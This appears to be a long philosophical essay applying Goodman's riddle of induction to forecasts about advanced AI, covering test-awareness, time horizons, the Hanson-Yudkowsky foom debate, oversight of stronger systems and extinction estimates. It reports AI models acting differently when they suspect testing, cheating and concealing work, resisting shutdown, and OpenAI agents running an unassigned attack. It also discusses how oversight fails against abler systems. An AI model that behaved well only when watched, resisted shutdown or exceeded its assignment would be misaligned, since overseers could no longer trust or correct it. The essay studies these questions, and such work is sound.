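"Testgood" resembles "grue" but differs in two ways. Looking at an emerald doesn't change its colour, whereas a model's belief that someone is testing it could well change what it does. Also, "grue" is a philosopher's invention, but people have long projected "behaves well when watched" onto schoolchildren and onto drivers who brake for speed cameras. A forecaster who relied on entrenchment would therefore struggle to rank "behaves well when watched" clearly below "behaves well".

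Jackson's condition does better, since it blocks the projection of good behaviour if we know that the model would have behaved badly outside a test. In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a test. The researchers intervened on this reasoning and showed that covert actions became rarer when the model believed it was being tested and more common when it did not. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model's recognizing tests. This does not show that the trained model would behave badly in real use, so Jackson's condition does not block the projection outright, but it is a reason to investigate whether the model would.

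How often models recognize tests is harder to establish. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The score is the probability of rating a random test as more test-like than a random real case, so guessing gives 0.5. The experiment measures what models can tell when asked, which may be more than they notice unprompted. Anthropic came closer to measuring unprompted recognition that year. It reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested in about 13 per cent of its conversations with an automated auditor. That figure misses any suspicion the model did not write down, and it depends on how artificial the auditor's scenarios were.

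The evidence from 2026 is less exact. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about its test environment, but did not give a rate. METR found it reassuring that the model's cheating and concealment were so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. But it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. A clean record would then support both the forecast that a model will behave well in real use and the forecast that it will misbehave there, and more clean tests of the same kind would not decide between them. Researchers would have to make tests that models can't distinguish from real use, or monitor real use.

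### What the new measures borrow from older ones

None of these predicates is entirely new. People have priced and planned work in hours for centuries, so "two-hour task" inherits entrenchment from a large family of predicates about jobs. But the older record supports only generalizations about people. A carpenter who can finish a four-hour repair can usually finish an eight-hour one, because the longer job is mostly more of the same. A model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and only tests on models can establish by how much.

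METR has also tried a measure based on money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a human achieve the same improvement. In a contest to train a language model faster, METR estimated that each one per cent gain in speed costs humans about $2,500, though it stressed the uncertainty. The six models it tested had horizons between zero and $3,300. Dollars are as familiar a unit as hours, but results from six models on one task are very little evidence for a forecast.

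The time horizon is well entrenched by comparison. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that Wall Street investors study the time-horizon chart and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars hoping it will keep rising. These projections further entrench the predicate without making the measurements more reliable.

Some forecasts based on the chart go far past anything METR has measured reliably. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times the 16-hour ceiling of the suite METR used until November, or about seven doublings. At the rates in the table above, those doublings would take between twenty months and nearly four years. OpenAI accurately projected GPT-4's loss across a larger increase, ten-thousandfold in computing power, but it could measure both computing power and loss exactly, and it could check the projection as soon as training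 finished. The time horizon depends on how long tasks take people, and those estimates become guesswork well before tasks reach a year. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its January suite that take eight hours or more.

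## When "technology" and "agent" give opposite predictions

People worry most about an AI system much more capable than everyone in charge of it, and no system measured so far is close to that. To predict how such a system will behave, forecasters have to rely on older cases. In 2008, before there were any large language models to measure, two forecasters argued at length about how to choose those cases.

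The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who then shared a blog, disagreed about whether an AI could improve itself quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Both expected machine intelligence to have an almost unprecedented impact. But Hanson put the chance that a single program would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 per cent, and he thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10 per cent.

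### Abstractions with a record

Hanson's first precedent was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. If a small team could get far ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools, Engelbart's should have. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare Engelbart's mouse to a self-improving AI.

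They soon found that they were really arguing about which concepts to use. Hanson called these concepts abstractions, because each ignores some details of a thing to bring out others. Someone deciding whether to hold up a hammer in a thunderstorm needs to know only that it is long and conducts electricity. Someone decorating a wall can sensibly compare the hammer to a mask with a similar texture and colour, but the comparison is useless for packing a toolbox. Hanson wanted to analyse the growth of AI using abstractions from the economics of growth, because they had been "vetted over decades by thousands of researchers".

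He still thought change could be fast. He classed the arrival of animal brains, human beings, farming and industry as sudden increases in the rate of growth, and suggested that after another such jump the economy might take between a week and a month to double. But he expected many people and firms to share in the gains, as they had increasingly done in earlier jumps.

Yudkowsky preferred "optimization". He thought the great breaks in history came from changes in how things search for better designs. Natural selection began when the first molecule that copied itself made occasional errors, and some of the altered molecules copied themselves better. An observer who had seen only stars and rocks could not have extrapolated from them to squirrels, but might have predicted something new by working out what copying with errors leads to. *Whence Your Abstractions?*, one of his posts in the debate,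 contrasts two ways of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates. One is to note that it has killed other people, and the other is to know how its poison acts on nerves and muscles. He trusted the second kind of reasoning more when circumstances change, though he expected it to give only loose, qualitative conclusions about AI.

Hanson and Goodman both prefer concepts that people have already used to make predictions, and neither prefers a concept just because it seems natural. Hanson's vetting requires some of those predictions to have succeeded, while Goodman's entrenchment requires only that people made them. After centuries of astrology, "born under Aries" is somewhat entrenched but still unvetted. Hanson's standard is better for someone who has to act on a forecast, but it can't replace Goodman's, because every success of "green" up to now would also have been a success of "grue".

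Hanson also relied on a concept much newer than the literature behind it. Economists have studied growth in detail mainly for the past few centuries, and few had ever put animal brains and factories in one class. Yudkowsky objected that to use one word for all these events was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". In Goodman's terms, Hanson's class has to inherit most of its entrenchment from ordinary classes of economic change. Yudkowsky is closer to Boyd, since he wants a class held together by a common cause.

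### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky later named the trouble with arguments like this one "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's precedents with its own and neither can win. His fullest statement of the complaint, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), starts with cases in which precedents work well. Students who planned to finish an essay ten days before the deadline typically finished one day before it. Anyone predicting when they will finish their next essay should ignore their plans and say one day before the deadline, because the same students, with the same habits, are writing the same kind of essay. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing one more ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls.

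Yudkowsky thought that self-improving AI didn't belong to any class of similar past cases. Hanson compared it to farming and industry. A commenter called taw compared belief in it to past beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. If Yudkowsky had to pick a comparison, he would have chosen the origin of life. Whatever happened, one of the three could say afterwards that his class had been the right one. *Inside/Outside View* gives a milder example, in which one person forecasts the effects of the internet from agriculture and another from television.

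In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson denied ever claiming that there was one true analogy. He used past jumps in growth only as a weak starting point, and in 2008 he put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half. He argued that people should find and refine their categories in a field that has tested them on many real problems, then judge how similar the new case is.

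Goodman's rules would settle some of these disputes by ruling out a class such as "farming if before 2030 and the origin of life afterwards". But people have long generalized about farming, the origin of life and failed prophecies, so the rules would not settle the original three-way dispute.

There is some evidence about whose method predicts better. In 2023 *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* checked the debate's predictions against later events and found five that were fairly easy to judge. Yudkowsky won two. He had dismissed Cyc, a vast hand-entered database of facts that Hanson thought promising, and he had expected ordinary AI to arrive before computer copies of human brains. Hanson won the other three. He had expected AI designs to converge on a standard, as designs in most industries do, so that different systems could easily share both what they had learned and improvements to their methods.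 He had also given more weight to computing power than Yudkowsky, who had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's.

The post concludes that Hanson did a little better and that his preference for tested abstractions looks like a good policy. But it scores only five predictions, and two of Hanson's wins depend on the same fact, that most developers now use similar neural networks. The scorer took all five from a single document, parts of which they had only skimmed, and one reviewer thought they had misread some of the evidence. The scorer also found other disagreements too vague to score. For example, the program AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games, which favours Yudkowsky's low opinion of accumulated human knowledge, but language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. None of the five predictions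 was about whether people could control an advanced AI, so the score is at best indirect evidence on that subject.

### A technology and an agent at once

Goodman never considered a dispute like this, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky argued in his terms. But his rules can be tried on any pair of generalizations that conflict, including these two:

- **T:** Every technology stays under human control.
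- **A:** Every agent abler than those directing it escapes their direction.

The two hypotheses conflict over any AI system that satisfies both antecedents. Writers already use both descriptions for the same systems. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) calls AI agents a new technology, then analyses them using the law of agency and the economic theory of people who act on behalf of others. The word "agent" needs some care because computer scientists and economists developed their ideas of agents in parallel, as Western University's *We the Doomers* describes. A lawyer and a program that books flights are both agents if we can predict their behavior from goals and beliefs, but nearly all the evidence for A comes from people and organizations. No present AI system is more capable than people at everything, so for now the conflict concerns future systems.

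Nearly every tool anyone has used is an instance of T, but T had counterexamples before any AI agent broke into Hugging Face. In 1986 the operators of the Chernobyl power station lost control of a reactor during a safety test. Two years later a student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself across the internet much faster than he had intended, and he could not stop it. Brazilian researchers bred African bees with European ones to get more honey in the tropics, and some swarms escaped in 1957. Their descendants reached Texas in 1990, and nobody has regained control of them.

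Some cases also support A. In 1598 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the dying ruler of Japan, made Tokugawa Ieyasu one of five regents for his five-year-old son. Ieyasu swore loyalty to the boy, but took power for himself within a few years and eventually destroyed him. However, A has counterexamples at least as clear as T's. Wilhelm II made Otto von Bismarck resign in 1890, although Bismarck was a far abler statesman. Patients also dismiss surgeons, and clients dismiss lawyers, every day.

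Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that fears of losing control to AI agents do not fit what economists have learned about agents who fail the people they work for. He suspected that a rich twelve-year-old choosing people to manage a fortune, or a child king choosing people to manage a kingdom, would do better with smarter agents. Stuart Armstrong replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* that agents do betray those they work for when they can get away with it, and that the surrounding institutions protect the rich child. A manager who steals the fortune faces courts, police and rival managers who are as clever as he is. Hanson had also written that the economic literature has not found smarter agents more troublesome, but a comment under Armstrong's post points out that this could be because nobody has modelled the question. Economists rarely study agents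 who are more intelligent than the people they serve.

Since both T and A are violated, Goodman's rules eliminate them before anyone compares their predicates. Most people who hold such views would respond by retreating to something weaker:

- **T′:** No technology takes charge of the people who made it.
- **A′:** Every agent abler than everyone who could hold it to account takes charge of those it serves.

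Escaped bees and runaway reactors do not violate T′, because neither took charge of anybody. A′ does not cover Bismarck or the surgeons, because other people could restrain them. Clear cases of A′ are rare, but the East India Company is probably one. In 1765 the Mughal emperor appointed it to collect his taxes in Bengal, where no one could hold it accountable to him. By 1803 its troops held Delhi, and the emperor was living on an allowance from the Company. Armies might be counterexamples, since many could overthrow the governments they obey and never have. But an army is superior only in force, and it depends on civilians for nearly everything else. If we exclude armies for that reason, a handful of cases support A′ and none clearly violates it.

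That leaves entrenchment, where "technology" is ahead of "agent abler than everyone who could hold it to account", even if we count only older generalizations about machines and inventions. The second predicate inherits some entrenchment from long experience with servants who became too powerful. In *The Prince*, for example, Machiavelli warned that a capable mercenary captain can never be trusted, because he will always seek his own greatness. But this record is much shorter than the one for machines.

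The consequents are harder to compare. People have often predicted that a regent or a general would seize power, but they have much less clearly projected "does not take charge of its makers" onto ploughs and steam engines. Before the nineteenth century hardly anyone imagined that a tool might take charge, so hardly anyone chose between the two predictions. If taking something for granted counts as projecting it, the consequents are about equally entrenched and T′ overrides A′. If it doesn't, A′ has the better consequent but T′ has the better antecedent, so neither overrides the other and both are nonprojectible. A tie seems the fairer verdict, because a difference that depends on how one classifies people's unspoken assumptions is not obvious enough for Goodman's rule.

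### "Only because they were less able than people"

Many people who expect to lose control of advanced AI reject T′ without mentioning agents. They say that the only reason technologies have never taken charge of us is that they were less able than we are. On the more cautious of two readings, this means only that the record covers less able technologies and provides little evidence about more able ones. "No technology less able than people takes charge of them" follows from T′, so the two hypotheses do not conflict in Goodman's sense. The cautious reading gives a reason to be less confident in T′, but it doesn't predict that anything will go wrong.

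A speaker who does predict that needs a consequent that contradicts T′. We can call a technology "weakheld" if it is less able than people and does not take charge of them, or if it is at least as able and does. If *Lx* stands for "*x* is less able than people" and *Kx* for "*x* takes charge of people", the definition is:

$$\text{Weakheld}(x) \leftrightarrow (Lx \wedge \neg Kx) \vee (\neg Lx \wedge Kx)$$

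This definition has the same form as that of "grue", with ability in place of the date. Every technology so far has been weakheld, so "All technologies are weakheld" fits the record exactly as well as T′ and makes the opposite prediction about advanced AI. But nobody has projected "weakheld", so T′ overrides that hypothesis, just as "All emeralds are green" overrides "All emeralds are grue".

The resemblance goes further, because past technologies also share any number of other properties, such as containing fewer than a septillion transistors, and each yields another predicate like "weakheld". A defender of "weakheld" can also move the line whenever a prediction fails, as one can move *t* from 2040 to 2041. When computers became better than people at arithmetic and then at chess without taking charge of anyone, the defender could always answer that these were not the abilities that matter.

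Excluding such predicates by requiring simple ones settles little, because two simple predicates can still lead to opposite forecasts. *Meta question here*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a class with a simple boundary is safer because it leaves people less room to fool themselves. Its example is cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Cryonics belongs to the class of things people do in the belief that they will live for centuries, along with alchemy and many religious practices. Supporters of cryonics would rather put it among medical treatments that have an accepted scientific theory behind them, a class that is also simple to state but leads to the opposite forecast.

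### Whether a mechanism rescues the reply

Good predicates can have the same form as "weakheld", so its form alone does not make it a bad one. Suppose a child has thrown only pine and birch into a pond. Every piece floated, so she concludes that all wood floats. Her father says that wood floats if it is lighter than the same volume of water and otherwise sinks. Both claims fit all the wood she has seen, but only his fits ebony, which sinks. He could know that his claim is right without having seen ebony, because he has seen stones, coins and bottles in water and knows that density determines whether something floats.

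The father can project "Everything denser than water sinks", which people have supported with many materials for over two thousand years, so he doesn't need a strange predicate. Similarly, someone who says that past technologies stayed under control because they were less able needs evidence from other things that greater ability leads to loss of control. Most things that are abler than those in charge of them are agents, so if the reply about ability succeeds, it does so by becoming A′.

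Contests provide the best evidence that ability matters. In chess, the rating system that Arpad Elo devised predicts the stronger side's average score from its lead of *d* points. If the weaker side starts with an advantage worth *h* points, such as an extra knight, a rough version of the formula is:

$$\text{expected score of the stronger side} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(d-h)/400}}$$

| Lead of the stronger side | No advantage for the weaker side | An advantage worth 400 points |
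|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

People who oversee an AI system also start with advantages, since they own the computers and can restart or retrain it. If control follows the pattern in the last column, it could hold through a long series of increasingly capable systems and then fail. The same unchanging relationship would explain both the success and the failure, without an arbitrary cutoff like the date in "grue".

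In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues applied this idea to language models, using four games in which one player tries to catch or outargue a stronger one. They estimated that oversight of a system 400 points stronger, even with intermediate models to help, would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in debate but only 9 to 14 per cent of the time in the other three games. These figures give the mechanism some support. But the stronger player in a game is trying to win, and the results do not show whether an advanced AI system would be trying to beat the people in charge of it. If their aims do not conflict, greater ability may only make the system more useful.

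An overhypothesis about control and ability gives similarly limited help. People have found cleverer animals harder to confine than duller ones of similar size. In the 1960s an orangutan called Fu Manchu repeatedly got out of his enclosure at the Omaha zoo by picking a lock with a piece of wire, which he hid in his mouth. Resourceful prisoners are also harder to hold. These cases support "In every kind of thing that acts for itself, abler members are harder to control", which makes losing control of advanced AI more credible. It doesn't establish that control will fail, since zoos still keep orangutans. A rival overhypothesis, "Each kind of technology is uniform in whether it takes charge of people", favours T′. Computers are its most relevant instance, because they already vary enormously in ability.

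Yudkowsky's best example in 2008 led to a similarly limited conclusion. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades, a trend known as Moore's law, and some forecasters expected the same pace to continue after machines became far more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky objected that the trend depended on human engineers. If their successors thought a million times faster, progress ought to speed up, though he could not say by how much. He also admitted that he struggled to think of past cases in which such reasoning had competed with simple extrapolation. The reasoning is sound within its limits, and it implies that more capable systems will be harder to control, by an unknown amount.

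### Proportions and wording

Few people who have thought about it hold anything as absolute as T′ or A′. They say that technologies very rarely take charge of people, or that agents usually do when nobody can hold them to account. These claims about proportions do not conflict in Goodman's sense. If at most one technology in a thousand ever takes charge of its makers, and two thirds of unaccountable agents do, a single AI system could take charge or never do so without contradicting either figure. The two claims still suggest very different odds that the system will take charge, but Goodman gave no rule for combining them.

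The verdict also depends on how we word the hypotheses. If we replace "technology" in T′ with "machine that somebody designed part by part", the record stays almost as long, but the hypothesis no longer covers trained models. If we replace it with "trained model", the hypothesis covers them, but the record shrinks to a couple of decades. Two people could therefore apply Goodman's rules correctly to slightly different classes and reach opposite conclusions.

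## What follows if no predicate is projectible

A hypothesis about AI can fail for different reasons, and what a forecaster should do next depends on the reason. The natural conclusion from these difficulties, that none of our concepts fit advanced AI and so nobody can predict what it will do, does not distinguish between those reasons. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) comes close to this view, calling AI "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet.

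| What is wrong with the hypothesis | Example | Goodman's verdict | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no observed cases | "All superintelligent systems seize power" | unprojectible | look for a wider hypothesis that has cases |
| A better entrenched rival overrides it | "All emeralds are grue" | unprojectible | see whether the rival is projectible |
| It ties with a rival | "All mushrooms with a ring are edible" | nonprojectible | try to break the tie, or claim less |

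Goodman gives the same verdict on the first two rows, but only one leaves a forecaster with a prediction. Someone who rejects "All emeralds are grue" because "All emeralds are green" overrides it can still predict that the next emerald will be green, while someone whose hypothesis has no cases has no prediction yet.

Overriding a hypothesis also doesn't make its rival projectible. T′, the claim that no technology takes charge of the people who made it, overrides "All technologies are weakheld", which predicts that technologies take charge once they are as able as people. But T′ also conflicts with A′, the claim that agents take charge if they are more able than everyone who could hold them to account, and neither overrides the other. So rejecting "weakheld" as a contrived predicate doesn't show that advanced AI will stay under control.

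### Claims about all superintelligent systems

A superintelligent system would be far more capable than any person at nearly everything. Nobody has built one, so the hypotheses "All superintelligent systems resist being switched off" and "All superintelligent systems let people switch them off" have no cases. Both are vacuously true at present, because a claim about every member of an empty class has no exceptions. But Goodman requires a hypothesis to be supported by actual cases before it can be projected, which rules out both.

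Observing things that aren't superintelligent would not settle whether superintelligent systems resist being switched off. "All superintelligent systems resist being switched off" is logically equivalent to "Everything that does not resist being switched off is not a superintelligent system", and every kettle is an instance of the second claim. Carl Hempel pointed out the same oddity in the 1940s with "All ravens are black", which is equivalent to "Everything that is not black is not a raven" and so has a white shoe as an instance. Quine answered in "Natural Kinds" that negative predicates such as "not a raven" are generally not projectible, even when the positive ones are. Even if kettles did count as evidence, hurricanes would support the opposite claim, that no superintelligent system resists being switched off, in the same way, because a hurricane can't be switched off and isn't superintelligent.

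A claim about superintelligent systems therefore has to follow from a wider hypothesis that does have cases, such as "All electronic machines stop when they lose power" or "Agents usually resist being stopped". A forecaster needs good evidence for the wider hypothesis and a reason to think superintelligent systems will belong to the class it covers. If the wider hypothesis ties with a rival, the claim about superintelligent systems does too.

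*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, imagines a world that has only ever contained tree shrews, with Mozart due to arrive in a few years. It argues that observers should predict he will be more intelligent, and that anyone who refuses because intelligence is hard to define will predict worse. That seems right, but what the observers could infer from his greater intelligence depends on what they had seen among shrews. If the cleverer shrews escaped from traps more often, the observers could expect Mozart to be hard to trap, but they would have no reason to expect him to write operas.

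In the same essay, the AI Futures Project compares intelligence to size, which is also hard to define in odd cases such as long thin snakes, though a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person. Size also shows how a projection beyond the observed range can fail. Galileo explained in 1638 why large animals need proportionally thicker bones. If an animal grew ten times as long, wide and tall, it would weigh a thousand times as much, but the cross-section of its bones would grow only a hundredfold, so each square centimetre of bone would carry ten times the load. Someone who had measured only mice and projected their proportions onto an elephant-sized animal would have predicted an animal that could not stand. Evidence that cleverer models are harder to control is a similarly uncertain guide to superintelligent systems unless we know why control gets harder.

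### Breaking a tie

If two hypotheses tie, the most direct remedy is a crucial experiment, which tests a case where they conflict. The forager can have her mushroom tested. Suppose some AI agents have tried to avoid being switched off. One hypothesis is that capable agents protect themselves whenever they have a long task to finish. Another is that models do so only if their training text contained characters who did. Researchers could train a model on text without such characters, give it long tasks and see whether it protects itself. If it does, the result violates the second hypothesis, and if it doesn't, the first.

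The tie between T′ and A′ is much harder to break by experiment. They conflict only over an AI system that nobody can hold to account, and if A′ is right, the people who ran that experiment could not end it. A safe experiment would need someone outside the system who could stop it, but A′ makes no prediction about a system that someone can stop. Researchers could try to make the system believe that nobody can stop it, but a very capable system might detect the deception.

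Rivals may also agree about everything that can be tested soon. In July 2025, people from the *AI 2027* and AI as Normal Technology camps looked for strong disagreements about the near future at a two-day workshop. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) were surprised to find none, as they write in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk. Both camps expected AI to be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", systems that can do virtually everything that top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Earlier evidence therefore tends to fit both views. The essay calls for measures that would show in advance which future is coming, which would amount to a crucial experiment.

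Another way to break a tie is to look for an overhypothesis that favours one side. As with the Arctic ravens, this goes beyond Goodman's own rules. Suppose that every model built on a certain base model has resisted being switched off, and no model given a certain kind of safety training has. A developer now applies that training to that base model. The two generalizations give conflicting predictions about the new model, and their predicates are about equally entrenched.

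Records of other models could help. Suppose that researchers have compared 20 pairs of models with the same safety training but different bases, and in 18 of them both models behaved alike when someone tried to switch them off. Of 20 pairs with the same base but different safety training, only 11 behaved alike, little more than one would expect by chance. Safety training is then a much better guide to this behaviour than the base model is. If we start from even odds and treat the two records as independent, the odds that the new model will not resist are:

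$$\frac{0.90}{0.10} \times \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 7.4$$

That is a probability of about 88 per cent. The numbers are invented, but laboratories could collect real ones, since they train many models that share some features and differ in others. The result would apply to further models of roughly the same kind. Whether it applied to a superintelligent system would again depend on which class that system belonged to.

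Goodman's remaining remedy is to project a weaker hypothesis. In a footnote, he gives the example of someone who cannot choose between "square" and "round" but may still be able to project "square or round". This hypothesis follows from each of the stronger ones, so it conflicts with neither in his sense, and the tie between them does not block it. It is still informative because it rules out other shapes, such as triangles.

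*Common Ground* applies this remedy to AI. Its authors disagree about whether AI will transform the world within a decade, but they all accept that it will be at least as big a deal as the internet, which rules out its mattering very little. They also agree that nobody has solved the problem of training AI systems to behave in line with human values, but disagree about whether other means of control will keep working as systems become increasingly superhuman.

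A weaker claim can still be false, even if rivals accept it. One of the shared predictions in the Asterisk essay was that, before strong AGI, AI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents spent several days on an attack that nobody had assigned to them. Several days may not count as a long period, but the prediction looks less safe than it did when both camps signed it. A claim can also be weakened until it excludes nothing, as with "Advanced AI will either take charge of people or not," which follows from both T′ and A′.

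### Whether scepticism about AI spreads to everything else

One can always define a grue-like rival that predicts the opposite of a hypothesis, whether the hypothesis is about advanced AI, emeralds or bread. Some people would conclude that no inference from past cases to advanced AI is any good, but the same argument would show that we have no reason to expect the next loaf to be nourishing. A sceptic about AI in particular needs to show that a hypothesis has no past cases to support it, or that it ties with a serious rival.

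Many hypotheses that cover advanced AI have neither fault. Any AI system that runs on electronic hardware will stop if it loses power, as every electronic machine has done. It will turn nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts must remove about 100 megawatts of heat. No signal has ever travelled faster than light, so a part of the system will wait at least 67 milliseconds for an answer from another part 10,000 kilometres away. Greater intelligence gives us no reason to doubt any of this. "Electronic machine" and "signal" are well entrenched, their records are enormous, and the only rivals are predicates like "stops without power unless superintelligent", which nobody has projected.

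Goodman held that rules of induction should fit the inferences people accept on reflection. This standard also counts against a ban on all inferences about AI. Engineers designing a data centre for a model that doesn't exist yet expect to need cooling, and nobody considers this reckless. If a rule forbids that inference, we should change the rule. Accepted practice took shape before advanced AI and might be a poor guide to it, but the same doubt applies equally to anything new, including emeralds from a new mine.

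The sceptic's better reply is that the surviving generalizations are too general to guide decisions. Advanced AI uses electricity, for example, but so do toasters. People who fear advanced AI and people who welcome it all accept that a machine stops when someone cuts its power. They disagree about whether anyone will be able to cut it, or will want to. A fact helps with a decision only if it makes one option look better than another, and the fact that machines stop without power doesn't seem to do that.

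The reply is mistaken for some decisions. Since AI systems need hardware and power, governments can find out where the largest ones run, and operators can keep an off switch that the system can't reach. These steps make sense only because the general facts hold. But nobody can work out from general facts whether to build a superintelligent system, or how likely it is to kill everybody. The sceptic is largely right about those questions, which are the ones people most want forecasts to answer.

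### The dispute over extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should disregard forecasts of the chance of human extinction from AI. They object to governments restricting people's freedom because of these forecasts, not to people making them as an academic exercise. In their view, a government owes the public a justification for such restrictions, and a number that comes only from somebody's intuition doesn't provide it.

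Narayanan and Kapoor look first to past cases to justify an estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. Car insurers can justify their risk estimates this way, since the estimates might vary by only 20 per cent or so depending on which past drivers they use. Political events are harder to classify. The forecaster Philip Tetlock noted that a Greek exit from the euro in 2015 could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI resembles past events even less than a Greek exit did, though they grant that this is a difference of degree.

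A claim that has no observed cases can sometimes be derived from wider hypotheses that have many. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact big enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can work out from them how often larger ones should occur. They can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nothing comparable exists for AI, where the unknowns concern technical progress and how people will govern it.

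Without cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12 per cent or more. The median estimate among superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting other events, was 0.38 per cent. The participants debated for months and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds.

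Narayanan and Kapoor argue against settling the matter by trusting whoever has the best record, because a record can hardly show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine a forecaster F who always gives the true probability, and a forecaster G who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. They compare the two using the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance of outscoring G.

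That number is so large because they assume that F and G forecast different events, which means that most of the difference in their scores is luck. If both answer the same questions, much of the luck cancels out. Let *p* be the true probability of an event and $\varepsilon$ the lowest probability that G will give. When *p* is below $\varepsilon$, F's expected lead on the question is:

$$p \ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}$$

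This averages about $\varepsilon/4$, or 0.0025 if $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 per question. F then has a 95 per cent chance of being ahead after roughly $(1.64 \times 0.05 / 0.0025)^2$ questions, or about 1,100. If the questions also cover more likely events, as in the original example, it takes about a hundred thousand. A tournament with a thousand questions about rare events would be very large but possible, so a record can reveal this fault. It still would not show that someone who predicts rare floods well can also predict extinction from AI well, because that requires projecting from one class to another.

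### What the critics answer

Freitas-Groff had already tried to provide the past cases that Narayanan and Kapoor say are missing. His survey covers new species, known threats to humanity and faulty products as well as inventions. The table gives some of his estimates of how often things went badly in each class, or would be expected to.

| Class of cases | What he estimates | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
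|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals of a newly capable species | share of other species that die out | 67% | 6.69% |
| Consumer products | share with a serious defect | 58.5% | 2.29% |
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids | chance of human extinction | 0.056% | 0.005% |

Freitas-Groff combines such classes in different ways and gets starting estimates for human extinction from AI by 2070 that range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His estimates of how much of humanity's present resources AI would control range from 5 to 60 per cent.

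These figures support both sides. Relevant classes exist, but the highest estimate of extinction is over 1,600 times the lowest, the kind of spread Narayanan and Kapoor complain about. The classes also count different outcomes, from faulty car brakes to the end of humanity. Freitas-Groff doesn't think this disagreement makes the exercise useless, because the exercise shows which class a high or low estimate depends on. For example, people worry more when they give more weight to what humans did to other animals. A vague disagreement about danger then becomes a more specific one about whether AI is like a new species.

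Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities in policy in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman argues that numbers make it possible to hold forecasters to account and usefully supplement tools such as scenario planning. Such accountability works well for questions that someone can check within a few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasts of AI's economic effects. But if a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to check it. Numbers can also hide disagreement. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15 per cent, about a thousand times what Narayanan and Kapoor would call optimistic.

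Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. The most telling criticism came from a reader who commented under their essay, asking how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. The lack of a justification for a figure of 10 per cent doesn't imply that the true figure is low, any more than a tie between two hypotheses about a mushroom implies that it is safe to eat.

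Narayanan and Kapoor can answer part of this by appealing to the burden of proof. They hold that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their estimates, including against the charge that forecasters drawn to the subject tend to be worried about it already. This principle concerns legitimate government and gives no reason to think that AI is safe. A critic can accept it and still object that people who build dangerous systems also impose risks on others without their consent.

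Someone who wants to halt AI development because of the danger therefore needs a wider hypothesis that has known cases and plainly covers advanced AI, and must show that no equally good rival predicts the opposite. A probability alone is not enough. Someone who merely denies that anyone has met this standard needs no forecast of their own. But the claim that restrictions would make extinction more likely is also a forecast, so the same standard applies. Anyone making it would need past cases in which restricting a technology increased the danger from it, and a reason to class AI with them.

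### Deciding without an agreed number

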